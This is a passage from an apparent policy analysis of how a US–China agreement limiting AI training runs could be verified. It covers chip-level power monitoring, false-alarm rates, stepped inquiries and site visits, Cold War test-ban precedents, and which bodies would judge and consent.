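A large hidden run would still stand out, because its chips work together. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, a verifier would see about 32 every ten seconds. If 8,000 chips began training, thousands of alarms would start almost at once. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when, for example, 200 chips raised one within ten seconds. If the errors were independent, chance would almost never produce that many. Often they wouldn't be independent, because a software update can change the current drawn by every chip in a building on the same afternoon.

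The verifier could also require different kinds of evidence to agree. Suppose a check of the network traffic and a check of the chips' own counters each wrongly flag 1% of honest periods. If the three methods make unrelated errors, the number of alarms on which all three agree is

11,000 × 1% × 1% ≈ 1 an hour.

Requiring all three methods to flag a violation also makes it easier to miss one. If each method independently catches 95% of violations, all three will flag only 86% of them. The verifier could compensate by looking at a longer period, because a training run lasts for weeks and gives each method many chances to detect it.

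Using fewer meters would also reduce false alarms. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, three of 2,000 honest facilities raised a false alarm during a day. If each meter covered 1,000 chips, 100,000 chips would need 100 meters, which at that rate would raise about one false alarm a week. A small team could investigate every one. But a group of 1,000 chips may be doing several permitted jobs at once, including small training runs, and the verifier would have to work out which job caused the alarm.

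Even a low rate of false alarms leaves room for disagreement about each of them. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 clusters, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, and expects to catch a hidden run within a day with a probability of 87%. An official who is sure that exactly one cluster is cheating will put the chance that a given alarm is real at

0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 1.0) ≈ 47%.

An official who sees only a 1% chance that at least one cluster is cheating will put the chance that the flagged cluster is cheating below 1%. A more suspicious official can do the arithmetic just as correctly and get a higher figure. They disagree about the other country, and the alarm does little to change that.

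### From an alarm to a finding

Kimpson compares an alarm to what nuclear inspectors call an anomaly, which starts an inquiry but isn't in itself a violation. The comparison fits because an alarm means only that the chip's current doesn't resemble the declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time even when the chip's undeclared calculations were unrelated to AI.

The inquiry could go through five steps, and most alarms should end at the first or second:

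| Step | What the verifier does | What it can expose | How a cheat might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | Watches the same chips more closely | When jobs start and stop, and how the chips behave | A brief violation may already be over |
| Sampled re-execution | Has auditing machines re-run records from the time of the alarm | Whether the records pass, plus any hidden leak from the machines | An approved program may have served a forbidden purpose |
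| Wider disclosure | Asks for logs, settings or code that explain the alarm | Training methods, project names, customers | Arguing about what to disclose gains time |
| Site visit | Inspects chips, cables and meters, and interviews staff | Layout, suppliers, security routines, exact locations | Notice of the visit leaves time to remove equipment |
| Finding | Presents its evidence that a breach did or didn't occur | The evidence, and any spies or intercepts behind it | Divided judges may leave the matter open |

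Even the repeat test can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, as well as text that users had typed. Closer observation gives the verifier more of these signals. The detailed recording should therefore stay behind an information barrier that releases only the alarm.

Re-execution can use hashes that network taps saved before the alarm, so the operator can't alter the records afterwards. This works only if the suspicious activity produced network traffic to check.

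Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask the prover for clarification, which may be enough if a technician has replaced a power supply. The verifier could then examine the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. These checks take up the prover's time and money, which gives the prover a reason to keep its declarations accurate. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an anomaly by having a plant's whole inventory counted again.

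If doubts remain, the automatic tests could release more than a yes-or-no answer. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some of the data. They would let the prover's employees examine the evidence before any foreigner does, and let the verifier read the code only as a last resort. This order protects secrets better than it detects cheating, because a company's employees may be reluctant to report their employer.

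In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off the suspicious cluster until the inquiry ends. That would stop a violation on those chips, but a mistake would be expensive. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour, so losing 100,000 of them for a week would cost about $34 million, not counting the effect on customers who lose their service. A rival could also abuse this power by treating weak evidence as an emergency just before a competitor releases a product.

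Deadlines matter as much as the order of the steps. If the repeat test takes one day, re-execution three days, an argument about disclosure two weeks and a site visit another ten days, the inquiry lasts 28 days. That is almost as long as the example run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes 29 days.

Suppose combined signals produce 100 alarms a day, and the repeat test, re-execution and wider disclosure each clear 95% of the cases they receive. Of 36,500 alarms a year, about 1,800 would go to re-execution, 90 to wider disclosure, and four or five to a site visit. But if each of the three steps wrongly clears one in ten of the real violations it receives, only 73% of real violations would reach a site visit.

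A patient cheat could exploit the verifier's habit of dismissing alarms. Small violations, spaced far apart, would each look like another fault but might add up to something useful. The verifier can keep a running total of unexplained anomalies at each site. If an honest site has one a month on average, the chance of 25 or more in a year is less than one in a thousand. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that the penalties accumulate if such cases recur. This would deter cheats, though it would sometimes punish an honest operator with bad luck or old equipment.

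### Three inspections or seven

States will want to limit site visits more than any other step, and the number allowed could become the main dispute. That happened in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious places. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted seven.

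Daley calls each figure a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither followed from the science. Suppose the instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests. Inspectors who chose three tremors at random would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and choosing seven would raise that to 55%. A government might accept 28% if it expected detection to deter cheating, or reject 55% if it expected the other side to cheat. Moscow also had a reason to keep the number of inspections low, because they could serve as cover for spying.

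The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground because the two sides couldn't agree how to verify a ban there. Negotiators might narrow an AI agreement in the same way, for example by covering training runs in large declared data centres but leaving out research or military sites.

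Better instruments didn't end disputes over nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration used seismic readings to accuse the Soviet Union of probably exceeding this limit. Many seismologists replied that the American formula, which was based on tests in Nevada, overstated the size of Soviet explosions because the ground at the Soviet site carried shock waves better. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Power meters would raise the same difficulty if the verifier set the threshold using its own chips. The remedy would probably be similar, with experts from both sides calibrating the meters together at each site.

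Daley argues that progress in AI could make such disputes worse. AI helps a verifier find signs of cheating in chip records and power readings, but the same analysis reveals more about the prover's projects, plans and weaknesses. The prover responds by releasing less data or making it less precise, which leaves the verifier with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt and demand more access. If the prover grants it, better analysis again reveals more than the parties intended. Daley's central claim, that improving one part of the problem can worsen another, extends the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described.

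This seems right for any data that the verifier can keep and reanalyse. It applies less to checks that release only a pass or a fail, because further analysis cannot extract more information than that result contains. Information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs could therefore interrupt the cycle where detection exposes secrets.

They are less useful against domestic opponents, and may even help them. A senator who asked why officials had dismissed an alarm might learn only that a sealed room in China had reported a pass. A long period without alarms wouldn't prove compliance either, because a monitor with a corrupted reference recording also raises no alarms. Since a treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, a minority can block one by demanding a standard of proof that no method meets.

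The United States would also have more false alarms and more investigations than China if both used similar equipment, because it has far more AI chips. Mahley made a related complaint in 2001 about visits to biological facilities. An equal quota of site visits would spare the United States the extra investigations, but China could then check a smaller share of American chips than the United States could check of Chinese ones.

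### Who would judge

Daley's proposal leaves the technical work to a jointly controlled secretariat. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. That would prevent some disputes, but probably not disputes over whether a breach has occurred. If American and Chinese officials have equal votes, either side can block a finding against itself. The UN Security Council has the same problem, since both countries have a veto there.

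The two governments could also do without a judge. In their Cold War treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each decided for itself whether the other was complying, and either could withdraw. They discussed doubtful cases privately in a standing commission. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends such a body because experts who meet regularly can clear up misunderstandings and technical violations before they become public accusations. Under this arrangement, a joint secretariat would only have to establish facts both sides accepted, such as whether a meter had worked properly and whether a record matched its hash.

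Third countries might supply the inspectors. *AI needs trust*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests Australia and argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments. Australia has relevant experience, including a trial visit to a biotechnology company for the bioweapons talks. But it is a close ally of the United States, and it chairs the Australia Group, which China wanted to abolish during those talks. Beijing would probably accept Australian inspectors only as part of a wider team.

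Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear verification and proposes an "expert verification exchange". Panda recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and warns against planning for the worst case. That warning applies to alarms, because a verifier who treats every unexplained reading as the start of a secret project will never be satisfied. An exchange could also help with the shortage of Chinese specialists that the Berkeley workshop noticed. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors can check limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI.

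### Who would consent

Neither government has said publicly that it would accept foreign monitoring of its training runs. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to the channel for AI incidents and, as Wu reports, to speed up work on communication in a military crisis. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the accompanying talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would start by November. The two governments could eventually use the incident channel to discuss alarms, but each decides for itself what to report.

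*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop under human control. Xi's statement is compatible with verification but doesn't commit China to it, and in 2025 his government treated possible tracking features in Nvidia's chips as a security risk. Trump has shown some interest in verification by proposing an AI system to check the bioweapons ban, but his administration did little to follow it up. Distrust is also still growing in other areas. Udinmwen notes that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies when the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should control military AI.

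Developers have gone further than the governments, at least in principle. The leaders and senior scientists who signed the July statement asked for tools to pace AI development, though their request doesn't oblige any of them to admit inspectors. Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI and international security on 23 September. The most concrete steps so far are tools that companies have built, such as Anthropic's prototype for proving inference and Nvidia's software for checking where some of its chips are.

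A company may readily accept a proof it designed itself and can run on its own machines. Its consent matters less once an alarm leads to a demand for logs, code or a site visit, because the demand comes from a rival government and concerns national security as well as trade secrets. The US and Chinese governments would have to decide in advance whether to order a company to comply. They would also have to impose the same duty on their own military and intelligence sites, or a cheater could move the forbidden work there.
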